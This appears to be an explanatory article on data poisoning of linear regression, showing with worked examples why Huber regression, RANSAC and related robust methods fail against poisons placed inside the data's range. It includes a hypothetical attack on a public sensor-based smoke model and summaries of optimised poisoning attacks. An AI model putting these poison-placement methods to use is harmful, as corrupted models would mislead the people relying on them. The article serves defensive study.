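# Robust regression against data poisoning: why Huber regression and RANSAC fail when poisons lie inside the data

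## Linear regression, poisoned training data, and three ways a poison can lie inside the data

Robust regression methods fit a line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, to data that is partly bad. Two of the best known are Huber regression, which counts a large error in proportion to its size instead of its square, and RANSAC, which fits lines to small random samples and keeps the one that fits the most data points closely. Both date from a time when bad data meant accidental errors, such as mistakes in measurement or recording. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data to make the fitted model wrong. The attacker also chooses where those examples lie, and has good reason to avoid the places where a statistician would look for outliers.

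### Least squares on five points

Linear regression predicts one number, the response, from one or more other numbers, the features. With a single feature x, the model is a line, wx + b. With several features, w becomes a list of weights, one for each feature. As an example, consider estimating smoke at ground level from satellite images, using made-up data for five places. The feature is a haze score from 1 to 5, and the response is a ground sensor's reading of fine particles, in tens of micrograms per cubic metre.

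| Haze score x | Reading y | Prediction | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A residual is the difference between a point's response and the model's prediction for it. Least squares chooses the w and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, which here gives w = 0.9 and b = 1.3. The squared residuals add up to 1.90, so their average, the mean squared error (MSE), is 0.38. An MSE is always computed on a specific set of points. This matters when an attacker poisons the training data, because the MSE on that data can then diverge from the MSE on clean data.

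Leverage measures how much a point's feature values let its response move the fitted line. With one feature it equals 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S, where n is the number of points, x̄ is the mean of the feature and S is the sum of squared distances from that mean (10 in the example). If we raise one response by 1 and refit, the prediction at that point rises by its leverage. Raising the reading at haze score 5 by 1 lifts the line there by 0.6. The same change at haze score 3 lifts the line by 0.2 and doesn't change the slope. Because leverage depends only on the features, a point can have high leverage and do no harm if its response agrees with the line.

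Practitioners often add a penalty on the weights, called regularisation, to keep the model from fitting noise. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all of them. LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets some to exactly zero. Neither penalty distinguishes clean training points from poisoned ones.

### What the attacker knows, adds and wants

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The regression attacks discussed here insert samples. A clean point is a training example that the attacker neither supplied nor altered, and a poison is one the attacker added to change the fitted model.

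The smoke example has a real counterpart in PurpleAir, a network of low-cost particle sensors that members of the public install. According to *A model for rapid PM2.5 exposure estimates in wildfire conditions*, the network had grown to over 6,500 outdoor sensors in California by the end of 2021, without quality control or validation, and some sensors may be in unsuitable places. *Wildland Fires Worsened Population Exposure to PM2.5 Pollution* describes a smoke model trained on calibrated PurpleAir readings and readings from regulatory monitors. Anyone who buys a sensor might therefore be able to supply training points, choosing the features by where they hang the sensor and the response by what air reaches it. A hypothetical attacker could put a sensor in a filtered box in a smoky district, where it would report a low but ordinary number. The modeller can't simply discard extreme readings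 either. During the Camp fire in California, PurpleAir sensors reported more than 200 micrograms per cubic metre while the highest regulatory reading was about 100, because no regulatory monitor was near the plumes.

A threat model states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. NIST calls attackers white-box if they know the training data and the model in full, black-box if they know little or nothing, and gray-box if they fall in between. Papers on regression use these terms more loosely. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who lacks the training set but can collect a substitute, and who knows the features and the learning algorithm. NIST's definitions would make this attacker gray-box. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) considers an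 attacker who knows the training data, the features and the model, but not which defence the victim uses. A defence that fails against this attacker has failed an easier test than the worst case, in which the attacker also knows the defence.

The attacker can add p poisons to n clean points and can usually set both their features and their responses, but only within a permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues rescale every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1 and keep the poisons within the same limits. Without such limits, a single point with an extreme enough response could move a least-squares line arbitrarily far. Researchers disagree about how large p can be. Jagielski and colleagues observe that earlier work rarely went above 20 per cent of the training set, on the assumption that an attacker can control only a small fraction of the participants in, say, a crowdsourcing scheme.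 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that sensors and other networked devices tend to come from a few suppliers and share their weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort. Both views are plausible, the first for an attacker who must install a sensor to add each point and the second for one who has found a flaw in the sensors' software.

Papers report the amount of poison in two ways. The poisoning rate ε is the poisons' share of the whole training set, p/(n + p), but other work quotes the ratio of poisons to clean points, ρ = p/n. Adding one poison to the five clean points above gives ρ = 20 per cent but ε = 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. To convert between them, ε = ρ/(1 + ρ) and ρ = ε/(1 − ε). Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use ε. Jagielski and colleagues define both (their text prints the rate as n/N, with N the total, but the formula beside it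 fits only p/N). *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020), a study of database indexes, uses "poisoning percentage" for 100·(p/n), which is somewhat larger than 100·ε for the same attack.

An availability attack, also called indiscriminate, aims to raise the error on predictions in general until the model is useless. An integrity attack, also called targeted, aims to change chosen predictions and tries to leave the rest alone. This is hard to do with a straight line because moving it at one place also moves it at others, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that targeted attacks on linear regression do affect other predictions. They study availability attacks, as do Jagielski and colleagues. According to NIST, availability attacks usually cause a sharp drop in ordinary performance figures. A defender can detect this drop only after training,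 and only with test points that the attacker did not supply.

### The attack as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses points first and the learner then fits a model to the mixture, so the attacker has to choose with the refit in mind. Write D for the clean training set, P for the poisons and V for a set of clean points kept for validation. The attack then consists of two nested problems:

- Outer problem (the attacker): choose at most p points P within the permitted range so as to maximise the MSE of the line (w\*, b\*) on V.
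- Inner problem (the learner): let (w\*, b\*) be the line that minimises the training loss on D and P together.

Researchers call this bilevel optimisation. For a targeted attack, V contains only the points whose predictions the attacker wants to change. The optimisation is difficult, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), because the attacker must determine how the added points will change the model's weights during training. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) says attackers usually train the model on the poisoned data until it converges, adjust the poisons against the resulting model, and train again. Even when the inner problem is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, the outer problem generally isn't, and the attacker may find good poisons but not the best ones.

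With a single poison and plain least squares, no search is necessary. Let r be the distance between the poison's response and the clean line, and let q be 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S, with the poison's own feature value for x and the clean points' values for everything else. Solving the inner problem exactly shows that the MSE on the clean training points rises by

r²q / (n(1 + q)²).

The boxed sensor has haze score 5 and reading 2. The clean line predicts 5.8 there, so r is 3.8 and q is 0.6, and the formula gives a rise of 0.68. The MSE on the five clean points goes from 0.38 to 1.06, and the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.425. No other single point with a haze score between 1 and 5 and a reading between 2 and 6 does more damage, and only the opposite corner (haze score 1, reading 6) does as much. The rise depends on the square of the distance from the line and on q, so an attacker with few points aims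 for the corners of the permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradients of the two-level problem, where each step moves a poison further from the original line.

### Three meanings of "inside the data"

The corner point is inside the data in one sense and far outside it in another, and the literature does not distinguish these senses. Jagielski and colleagues describe their poisons as inliers, very similar to the true data. Yet their quick statistical attack samples points with the mean and covariance of the training set, then rounds the features to the corners of the range and sets the response to whichever limit does more harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use "inliers" to mean points near the clean regression line. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution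 Functions*, state that poisons "are not outliers", referring to entries in a sorted list. A defence that works against one of these kinds of poison may not work against another.

An **in-range poison** combines ordinary values into an unusual pair, such as a low reading in thick haze, so it passes a check on minimum and maximum values. Its residual from the clean line is large, but the defender has only a fit that the poison has already pulled towards itself. With two boxed sensors instead of one, the least-squares line passes 1.73 above their readings, while the honest reading at the same haze score lies 2.27 above the line, so the clean point has the larger residual. Two poisons among seven points is a high rate, but the mechanism does not depend on this toy example. Huber regression limits the influence of large residuals but not leverage, so a group of poisons at the edge of the range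 can still tilt the fit. RANSAC can fail if a line that runs near the poisons also fits enough clean points to be selected.

**Low-residual poison.** In this case, the attacker repeatedly submits a reading a little lower than the haze would suggest. Adding one poison at haze score 5 with reading 5.2 and another at haze score 1 with reading 2.8 lowers the slope from 0.90 to 0.77. Each poison lies 0.6 from the clean line, closer than two of the five clean points. After the refit, each has a residual of 0.33, smaller than that of four of the clean points. Huber regression uses the ordinary squared loss below its threshold δ, so it treats a poison that stays there just as least squares would. RANSAC counts any point below its inlier threshold as agreeing with the candidate line, so the poison adds support for the wrong line. Low-residual poisons are weaker, however. No matter how many such pairs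 the attacker adds at these positions and this distance, the slope cannot fall below 0.60, whereas a single corner point lowered it to 0.425. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues accept the weaker effect because a defender who notices the attack may discard the whole training set.

An **adjacent poison key** is a new key inserted right beside a legitimate one, which shifts every later key by one position. It arises in learned indexes, database structures that predict a key's position in a sorted list from a line fitted to keys and positions. Sato and colleagues use the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39 as an example. Inserting 12 moves 13 from position 3 to 4, and every key after it also moves by one. Position is the response in this regression, so five of the seven legitimate keys now have a different response. A poison key also counts as adjacent if a run of other poison keys joins it to a legitimate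 one, as 20 and 21 would join 22 to 19.

The attacker in this setting cannot choose a key's response, because the response is the key's position in the list, which depends on the other keys. Kornaropoulos and colleagues contrast this with ordinary regression, where adding a point is a "local" change that leaves every clean point's features and response as they were. Adding a key is a "global" change because it shifts the position of every larger key. Damage is also measured differently, as the MSE over all the keys in the list, including the poisons. Robust regression then faces a problem largely unrelated to thresholds or leverage, because the shifted responses contain no error to reject. While the poison key 12 stays in the list, 8 is the correct position for key 39, and a method that gives 12 no weight in the fit still fits the shifted positions of the other keys. Sato and colleagues argue,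 without testing it experimentally, that poisons within the range of the keys and right beside legitimate ones are hard for Huber regression and RANSAC to detect or mitigate.

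## 1964 to 1987: Huber's loss, RANSAC, and the errors they were built to resist

In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber published the loss function used in Huber regression. He was studying a simpler problem than regression, which was how to estimate one unknown quantity from repeated measurements when most errors follow a normal distribution and a few measurements are badly wrong. The least squares estimate is the average, which a single extreme value can shift by any amount. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's article the founding paper of a "stability theory of statistical procedures". Computer vision researchers introduced RANSAC 17 years later to handle a different kind of error.

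### Huber's contamination model and his loss

Huber assumed that each measurement comes from the distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the normal distribution and H is a contaminating distribution about which the statistician knows nothing. The share ε plays the same part as the poisoning rate. Huber ranked estimators by their large-sample variance under the worst possible H, and looked for the estimator with the best worst case.

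His main result covers only symmetric H, where errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Most attackers would break this assumption, since poisons that all push the estimate in the same direction do more damage than poisons that cancel each other out. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, proved a similar result that allows asymmetric contamination, but in a model where the bias tends to zero as the sample grows. An attacker who supplies a fixed share of the data causes a bias that more data does not reduce.

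The winning estimator minimises the sum of the following loss over all errors e:

- ρ(e) = e²/2 when |e| ≤ δ
- ρ(e) = δ|e| − δ²/2 when |e| > δ

Here δ is the Huber threshold. Huber also worked out which contaminated distribution is hardest for this estimator. Its density is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, which surprised him, as he had expected much heavier tails. Because a density must integrate to 1, this worst case fixes the relation between δ (in standard deviations of the noise) and ε:

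2Φ(δ) − 1 + 2φ(δ)/δ = 1/(1 − ε),

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For 5 per cent contamination δ comes to 1.40, and for 20 per cent to 0.86. With no contamination δ is infinite and the estimator is the mean. As ε approaches 1, δ approaches zero and the estimator becomes the median. The choice of δ therefore contains two guesses, one about how much of the data is bad and one about how noisy the good data is.

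### What the regression fit solves

In regression, the residual eᵢ = yᵢ − (wxᵢ + b) takes the place of the measurement error. At the minimum, the derivatives of the total loss with respect to b and w are zero, which gives two equations:

Σ ψ(eᵢ) = 0 and Σ ψ(eᵢ)xᵢ = 0.

Here ψ is the derivative of ρ. It equals e between −δ and δ, and stays at −δ below that interval and at δ above it. With several features, each has its own such equation. *Regularization of ℓ1 minimization for dealing with outliers and noise* (Flores and Briceño-Arias, 2013) interprets ψ(eᵢ) as the weight of each observation's influence on the fit. Under least squares ψ(e) = e, so a point 100 units from the line pulls 100 times as hard as a point one unit away, while Huber's loss caps the pull at δ.

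Huber's loss limits an outlier's pull on the fit but doesn't eliminate it. A point with an extreme response pulls with force δ no matter how extreme the response is, and twenty such points can pull with a combined force of 20δ. The second equation also multiplies each pull by the feature value, which the loss does not limit. *Conditional Selective Inference for Robust Regression and Outlier Detection* (2021) treats Huber regression as robust only against outliers in the response.

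With some losses, a point's influence on the fit falls back to zero when the point is far away. Flores and Briceño-Arias explain that the total loss is then no longer convex, and that finding its minimum can be infeasible even for problems of modest size. Huber's loss is convex, so an ordinary descent method finds the best fit.

### Eighty clean points and twenty poisons

In a simple example, 80 clean points lie exactly on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x, with x at the midpoints of 80 equal intervals between 0 and 1. An attacker adds 20 poisons at (1, 0), so ε is 20 per cent. Each poison is within the permitted range and 0.75 below the clean line. Least squares then gives a slope of −0.06, which has the opposite sign to the clean slope.

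For the Huber fit, write the new line as the clean line plus a change u + vx, and suppose that the poisons end up beyond the threshold while all clean points stay within it. Each clean residual is then −(u + vx), and each poison pulls with force −δ. The 80 clean feature values sum to 40 and their squares to about 26.7, so the two equations become

80u + 40v = −20δ and 40u + 26.7v = −20δ.

The solution is u = 0.5δ and v = −1.5δ, and the slope is 0.5 − 1.5δ. The assumption holds while δ is below 0.375, because the largest clean residual, at the right-hand end, is just under δ, and the poisons' residual of 0.75 − δ is larger than δ. At δ = 0.375 the Huber line meets the least-squares line.

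The slope is 0.425 with δ = 0.05, a large improvement on −0.06, but only 0.05 with δ = 0.3. The modeller has to choose δ using data that the attacker has poisoned. A common rule multiplies an estimate of the noise's standard deviation by 1.345, which keeps 95 per cent of the efficiency of least squares when all errors are normal. In the example the true noise is zero, but the residuals from the least-squares line have a standard deviation of 0.24. The rule therefore gives δ = 0.32 and a slope of 0.02. Refitting and estimating again doesn't help, because the least-squares line has the smallest possible sum of squared residuals, so no other line can bring the estimate below 0.24.

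A more careful modeller would use the median of the absolute residuals, which a minority of huge residuals cannot inflate. Scaled to match a standard deviation under normal noise, it comes to 0.26, which is slightly worse, because the 20 poisons have tilted the line and the clean points now have large residuals too. If the modeller alternates between fitting the Huber line and re-estimating the scale from this median, δ shrinks by about 6.5 per cent per round. In this noiseless example δ would eventually reach zero, but a modeller who stops after one or two rounds still has a nearly flat line.

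Poisons close to the line can do the same damage. If all 20 stay at x = 1 but lie only a distance r below the line, with r smaller than δ, all residuals stay within the threshold and Huber regression gives the least-squares line. The slope falls by 0.75r, and each poison is left with a residual of r/2 because the line has moved halfway towards it. The attacker can therefore increase r to 2δ before the cap takes effect. The slope has then fallen by 1.5δ, the same loss that the poisons at (1, 0) caused. With δ = 0.05, poisons 0.1 below the line do as much harm as poisons 0.75 below it. Huber's loss limits the damage, but the attacker gains nothing by placing the poisons farther away, where they would be easier to notice.

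### Breakdown points and least trimmed squares

Statisticians have long measured robustness by the breakdown point. *Analysis of A Nonsmooth Optimization Approach to Robust Estimation* (Bako and Ohlsson, 2014) defines it as the smallest proportion of points that, when arbitrarily corrupted by gross errors, can make an estimate unbounded. For least squares, one such point is enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows.

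The breakdown point depends on which parts of the data can be corrupted. Regression with absolute loss minimises the sum of |eᵢ| and is the limit of Huber regression as δ goes to zero. Flores and Briceño-Arias report that its breakdown point can be positive if only the responses are corrupted and the features stay fixed. If whole points, including their features, can take arbitrary values, its breakdown point is zero, the same as for least squares. Huber regression shares this weakness because a single point with a large enough feature value can outweigh all the others in the second equation.

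A breakdown point is also a poor guide to poisoning within a permitted range. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, and an attacker can cause wrong predictions with a finite estimate. If features and responses must lie between 0 and 1, the poisons in the example cannot send the estimate to infinity, but they can still reduce the slope from 0.5 to 0.05.

In the 1980s the Belgian statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed estimators with breakdown points near 50 per cent, the highest possible, and described them in a 1987 book with Annick Leroy. Least trimmed squares is the most relevant to poisoning. The modeller chooses a number h, and the fit minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. The remaining points don't affect the fit. With h = 80, least trimmed squares recovers the clean line exactly in both versions of the example, because the clean data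 has no noise and only the 80 clean points fit a line perfectly. When the clean points are noisy, a poison with a small residual can stay in the fit while a clean point with a larger one drops out.

Computation was the other obstacle, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 80 points from 100. Flores and Briceño-Arias note that all estimators with the highest breakdown point require solving hard global or combinatorial problems. TRIM, the 2018 defence against poisoning, also trims points but uses a faster approximate search.

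### When absolute loss recovers the exact line

Absolute loss is convex, has no threshold to set, and also returns the clean line exactly in the first version of the example. A point off the line pulls on it with force 1 at any distance, but a point exactly on the line can pull with any force between −1 and 1. If the clean points are noiseless, they all lie on the clean line, so their forces can balance those of the poisons.

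Bako and Ohlsson prove exactly when this works. Take any possible change to the line, u + vx, and add up how far it would move the predictions at the clean points. Then do the same for the poisons, counting those above and below the line with opposite signs. Absolute loss recovers the clean line, and no other, if the clean total is larger for every change except zero. The attacker sets the responses and can put the poisons on whichever sides make their contributions add up. A guarantee against any choice of responses therefore requires

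Σ |u + vxᵢ| over clean points > Σ |u + vxⱼ| over poisons, for every u and v that are not both zero.

Flores and Briceño-Arias derive the same condition in a different way. For each k, they compute the smallest share of the total movement that can remain after removing any k observations. Absolute loss tolerates k corrupted responses if that share is above one half.

In the example, the most dangerous change rotates the line around a point near x = 0.29. Lowering the prediction at x = 1 by one unit this way moves the clean predictions by 33.1 units in total. Absolute loss therefore still gives the clean line with 33 poisons at x = 1, or 29 per cent of the training set. With 34 poisons, the line jumps to the point (1, 0) and its slope becomes −0.56, whereas least squares with the same 34 poisons gives a slope of −0.21. One more poison takes absolute loss from a perfect answer to a worse one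 than least squares, so a defence that works well at low poisoning rates may fail at slightly higher ones.

The condition must hold in every direction, including directions that involve very few records. Suppose the smoke model has a yes-or-no feature for mountain sites, and only 10 of 10,000 clean records have it. The attacker adds 11 poisons that also have it, about 0.11 per cent of the data, with readings that are all too low by the same amount. Changing only the weight of this feature moves 10 clean predictions and 11 poisoned ones, so the condition fails. If the other records fix the remaining weights, absolute loss sets the mountain weight at the median of 21 values, of which 11 are the attacker's.

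Huber regression does little better. If the poisons lie more than about 1.9δ from the clean mountain records, the fit settles within 0.91δ of the poisons, where the small pulls of the 11 poisons balance the capped pulls of the 10 clean mountain records. Even least trimmed squares, set to discard 11 records, provides no basis for choosing between the two groups, because the remaining records fit perfectly whether it drops the 11 poisons or the 10 clean mountain records and any other record.

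### RANSAC and its count of random draws

RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, comes from a program for working out a camera's position from landmarks in an image. *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) distinguishes the feature detectors' measurement errors, where a detector finds the right landmark but places it slightly off, from their classification errors, where it mistakes something else for the landmark. Measurement errors are roughly normal and tend to average out, but classification errors are large and averaging does not remove them.

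Fischler and Bolles also show why a modeller can't simply keep deleting the point with the largest residual and refitting. Six of their seven points lie near a rising line: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The seventh, a gross error at (10, 2), has a leverage of 0.85, so the least-squares line runs close to it. The valid point (4, 4) has the largest residual and is deleted first. After refitting each time, the procedure deletes (3, 3) and then (0, 0), and it stops with the gross error still among the four remaining points. Fischler and Bolles call such an error a "poisoned point", although they mean an accidental error.

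The chicken-and-egg problem is plain enough. *A RANSAC Based Approach to Model Fitting and Its Application* describes it as two tasks that cannot come apart: judging a point requires a model, and estimating a reasonable model requires a judgement about the points. RANSAC gets round this by starting from as few points as possible:

1. Draw at random the smallest number of points that determines a model, which is two for a line.
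2. Fit the model exactly to those points.
3. Collect all points whose residuals are below the inlier threshold. They form the consensus set.
4. If the consensus set is large enough, refit the model to all of it, usually by least squares, and stop. Otherwise draw again.
5. After a fixed number of draws, use the largest consensus set so far or report failure.

The number of draws follows from a short calculation. Let g be the share of good points and m the sample size. A sample contains only good points with probability gᵐ, so k draws all fail with probability (1 − gᵐ)ᵏ. To have at least one good sample with probability z, the modeller needs

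k = log(1 − z) / log(1 − gᵐ).

When 20 per cent of the data is poisoned, RANSAC needs about 5 draws to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one clean sample for fitting a line. A model with 24 features and an intercept needs about 1,200 draws of 25 points each. Samples of 275 points require 2 × 10²⁷ draws, which would take about 65 billion years at a billion draws per second. Fischler and Bolles tabulated samples of up to six points, which was enough for lines, circles and camera positions. If a modeller caps the draws at 100, the chance of getting at least one clean sample is 32 per cent with samples of 25 points and practically zero with samples of 275.

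Even a clean sample can produce a bad model. When the data are noisy, a model that passes exactly through 25 points also fits their noise, and its predictions elsewhere can be so poor that few clean points fall within the inlier threshold.

These problems are minor for a line, and RANSAC easily handles the 20 poisons at (1, 0). Any two clean points define the clean line, which has a consensus set of 80 points. With an inlier threshold of 0.05, a line through the poisons has at most about 30 inliers. RANSAC returns a slope of exactly 0.5, while Huber regression with the same threshold gave 0.425.

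The result changes when the poisons are close to the line. Fischler and Bolles suggest setting the threshold one or two standard deviations above the average error so that it admits ordinary noise, but it then also admits poisons with errors of the same size. With the 20 poisons 0.04 below the line at x = 1, the clean line's consensus set contains all 100 points. RANSAC therefore rejects no points, and its final least-squares fit uses the entire poisoned training set and has a slope of 0.47.

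The poisons don't have to lie within the threshold of the clean line. If they lie 0.06 below it, its consensus set is only the 80 clean points. If RANSAC tries every pair of points, one of its candidates is a line through a poison and a clean point near the middle of the range. That line lies within 0.05 of all 20 poisons and 73 clean points, so RANSAC chooses it with a consensus set of 93. The seven points left out are the clean points nearest the poisons, whose responses conflict with the poisoned ones. The refit has a slope of 0.447, slightly worse than the 0.455 that plain least squares gives on all 100 points.

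Fischler and Bolles considered whether a wrong model might gather a large consensus set. They reasoned that if each point agrees with a wrong model with probability below one half, five points beyond the sample will all agree with it less than 5 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the agreements as independent, which is reasonable when detectors misidentify unrelated objects, but an attacker can place poisons so that they all agree with the same wrong model.

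### Where the two methods work

Both methods have a strong record against accidental errors. RANSAC works well when a few points are enough to determine the model and the errors are large and uncoordinated. Huber regression works well when the noise includes occasional extreme values. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) proves error bounds for it when there are more features than data points, and recommends it because errors in practice often have heavier tails than standard theory assumes. Flores and Briceño-Arias find that absolute loss handles a few gross errors remarkably well but ordinary noise poorly, which is a good argument for Huber's loss being quadratic for small residuals.

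The most striking result in Huber's favour concerns corruption that has nothing to do with the features. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, let an adversary corrupt all but a share α of the responses by arbitrary amounts. The adversary must fix the errors without seeing the features, and for this reason they call it oblivious. With d features drawn from a standard normal distribution and n data points, the squared error in the Huber weights is at most a constant times

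d/(α²n),

provided that n is at least a constant times d/α². The error therefore tends to zero as n grows, which is what statisticians mean by consistency, even if 90 per cent of the responses are bad. The price is more data: with α = 0.1, the bound requires 100 times as many points as with α = 1. Earlier work had needed a sample size that grew with the square of d. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) extends the approach to models in which most weights are zero by adding suitable penalties to the Huber loss.

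The running example shows why this works. If the 20 bad points are spread evenly over x instead of stacked at x = 1, and still lie far below the line, each still pulls with force δ, but the pull is the same on the left as on the right. The intercept falls by δ/4 and the slope stays exactly 0.5. Faulty smoke sensors that fail regardless of where they hang would have this effect. Someone who puts boxed sensors only in smoky districts has chosen the features and the errors together, so the theorem does not apply.

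Even against oblivious corruption, d'Orsi and colleagues require features that are not normally distributed to be "well-spread", meaning that no weighted combination of them has nearly all its size on a small set of data points. For such features, they also require the errors to be independent and symmetric. The mountain feature is not well-spread, because it is zero in all but a few records. Some condition of this kind is necessary, as they show with a data set in which all but a few rows of features are zero. Random corruption will probably hit every informative response there, and then no method can recover the weights.

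They add that against an adversary who sees the data, the error can tend to zero only if the share of outliers does too. *Model Repair* (2020) makes the same distinction for absolute loss. Exact recovery is possible with nearly all responses corrupted, provided the corruption affects only the responses and does not depend on the features. If it also affects the features, consistent or exact recovery is possible only when the corrupted share is below some small constant.

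Even corruption that isn't malicious can depend on the features. In *Asymptotic Characterisation of the Performance of Robust Linear Regression*, Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2024) study outliers whose responses are β times the true value plus noise. When β is zero, an outlier's error relative to the true line is minus the true value, which depends on the features, so the corruption isn't oblivious even though the response itself carries no information about them. Huber regression with a ridge penalty then finds the right proportions between the weights but makes them all too small, and more data doesn't correct this. For β below 1, Vilucchio and colleagues find that even the best non-negative penalty and the best δ do not remove the bias. Removing it requires either knowing the correct overall size of the weights or having a clean data set for calibration.

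They also looked for the δ that gives the best predictions on new data with the same mix of clean points and outliers. With ten data points per feature and 30 per cent outliers, once the outliers' noise had a smaller variance than the clean points' noise, the best δ became infinite, which makes Huber regression the same as ordinary least squares.

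## 2015 to 2018: optimised attacks on regression and the first test of Huber and RANSAC

Researchers first computed damaging poisons for classifiers, which predict a label instead of a number. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked classifiers based on LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the penalties of the other two. Each classifier fits a linear regression to labels of +1 and −1 by penalised least squares, and the sign of the prediction decides the class. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues adapted the attack to responses anywhere between 0 and 1 and used it to test Huber regression and RANSAC. Both defences did badly, though probably not for the reason the researchers gave.

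### The gradient through the refitted model

To improve a poison step by step, the attacker has to know how the fitted line would change if the poison moved slightly. Refitting after every trial move would be slow, so Xiao and colleagues use the equations that hold at the learner's optimum. For least squares with one feature and no penalty, these are

Σ eᵢ = 0 and Σ eᵢxᵢ = 0,

where the sums include the poisons. Both must still hold after the poison moves, so their derivatives with respect to its position must be zero. This gives two linear equations for the changes in slope and intercept. In general, if θ stands for the weights and the intercept, z for the poison and L for the training loss, the fit changes at the rate

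∂θ/∂z = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂z.

The attacker combines this with the derivative of their objective with respect to θ to get the gradient to follow. LASSO's penalty has no derivative where a weight is zero, but the equations at the optimum determine the value to use instead.

Adding a poison at haze score 5 with a reading of 3 to the same five smoke readings changes the fitted line to 0.55x + 2.0. According to the equations, lowering the poison's reading by 0.1 lowers the slope by 0.0125 and raises the intercept by 0.025, which should raise the MSE on the clean points by 0.026. Refitting the line shows an increase of 0.027.

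The attack moves one poison at a time along the gradient, returns it to the permitted range if it has left, and refits the model before moving the next. It stops when a full round barely changes the objective.

Xiao and colleagues tried this on a detector that uses counts of 114 keywords to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones. They trained it on 300 files and added up to 75 poisons, for a maximum ε of 20 per cent. LASSO's classification error rose from about 2 to 20 per cent. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage. With less than 5 per cent poison, LASSO's selected keywords already overlapped with its original selection little more than randomly chosen ones would. Ridge regression was slightly more robust, perhaps because it spreads its weights over more features and so depends less on each training point.

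LASSO has a reputation for robustness to accidental perturbations. Xiao and colleagues point out that its penalty reduces variance but increases bias, whereas poisoning adds a systematic bias. The reputations of Huber's loss and RANSAC are likewise based on uncoordinated errors.

### Moving the response as well as the features

Xiao and colleagues fixed each poison's label at the start because a label has only two values. In regression the attacker can also adjust the response, and Jagielski and colleagues extended the gradient to include it. Adjusting the response matters because the damage from a single poison grows with the square of its distance from the clean line, and an attacker who can change only the features has to keep each poison's initial response.

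They compared two rules for choosing the starting poisons, both of which copy the features of random training points. Inverse flipping replaces a response y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. In the smoke example, where readings run from 2 to 6, a copy of the point (3, 5) starts at (3, 3) under inverse flipping and at (3, 2) under boundary flipping. If only the feature can move, the inversely flipped copy ends at (5, 3) and raises the clean MSE by 0.37, while the boundary-flipped copy ends at the corner (5, 2) and raises it by 0.68. If the response can move too, both copies end at (5, 2).

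Boundary flipping can therefore make optimising the responses unnecessary, as seems to have happened when Jagielski and colleagues attacked LASSO on house prices. At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, boundary flipping led to an MSE of 0.172 whether the responses were optimised or fixed. Inverse flipping led to 0.054 with fixed responses and 0.052 with optimised ones, so optimising the responses did not help with inverse flipping either.

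The largest gain came from combining free responses with a different objective. When the attack maximised the MSE on a separate validation set instead of the penalised loss on the clean training points, the resulting MSE rose from 0.052 to 0.369, which is 6.83 times the result of the attack adapted directly from Xiao and colleagues. This error is very large for responses between 0 and 1, since predicting 0.5 for every house would give an MSE of at most 0.25. On the loan data, the best combination reached an MSE of only 0.038, compared with 0.027 for the adapted attack.

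No single combination worked best against every model and dataset. Jagielski and colleagues use the name OptP for whichever one did the most damage in each case.

Their statistical attack, StatP, uses no gradients. It samples points from a fitted normal distribution and rounds them to the corners of the permitted range. The attacker needs only rough statistics of the data and the ability to query the model. On the house data, StatP took about a tenth of a second and OptP took between five and seven minutes. StatP was usually somewhat weaker, but it matched OptP for ridge regression on two of the three datasets and beat it by 11 per cent for LASSO on the loan data.

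### What the attacks did to three datasets

The three datasets contain patients' doses of warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots), interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. Many variables are categorical, such as a house's neighbourhood. Jagielski and colleagues gave each possible value its own yes-or-no column, which produced 167 features for warfarin, 89 for loans and 275 for houses. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, split them equally between training, validation and testing, and averaged the results over five runs. They raised the poisoning rate from 4 to 20 per cent in steps of 4 percentage points.

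OptP raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model. The relative increase was smaller on the loan data, because a linear model already fitted it poorly.

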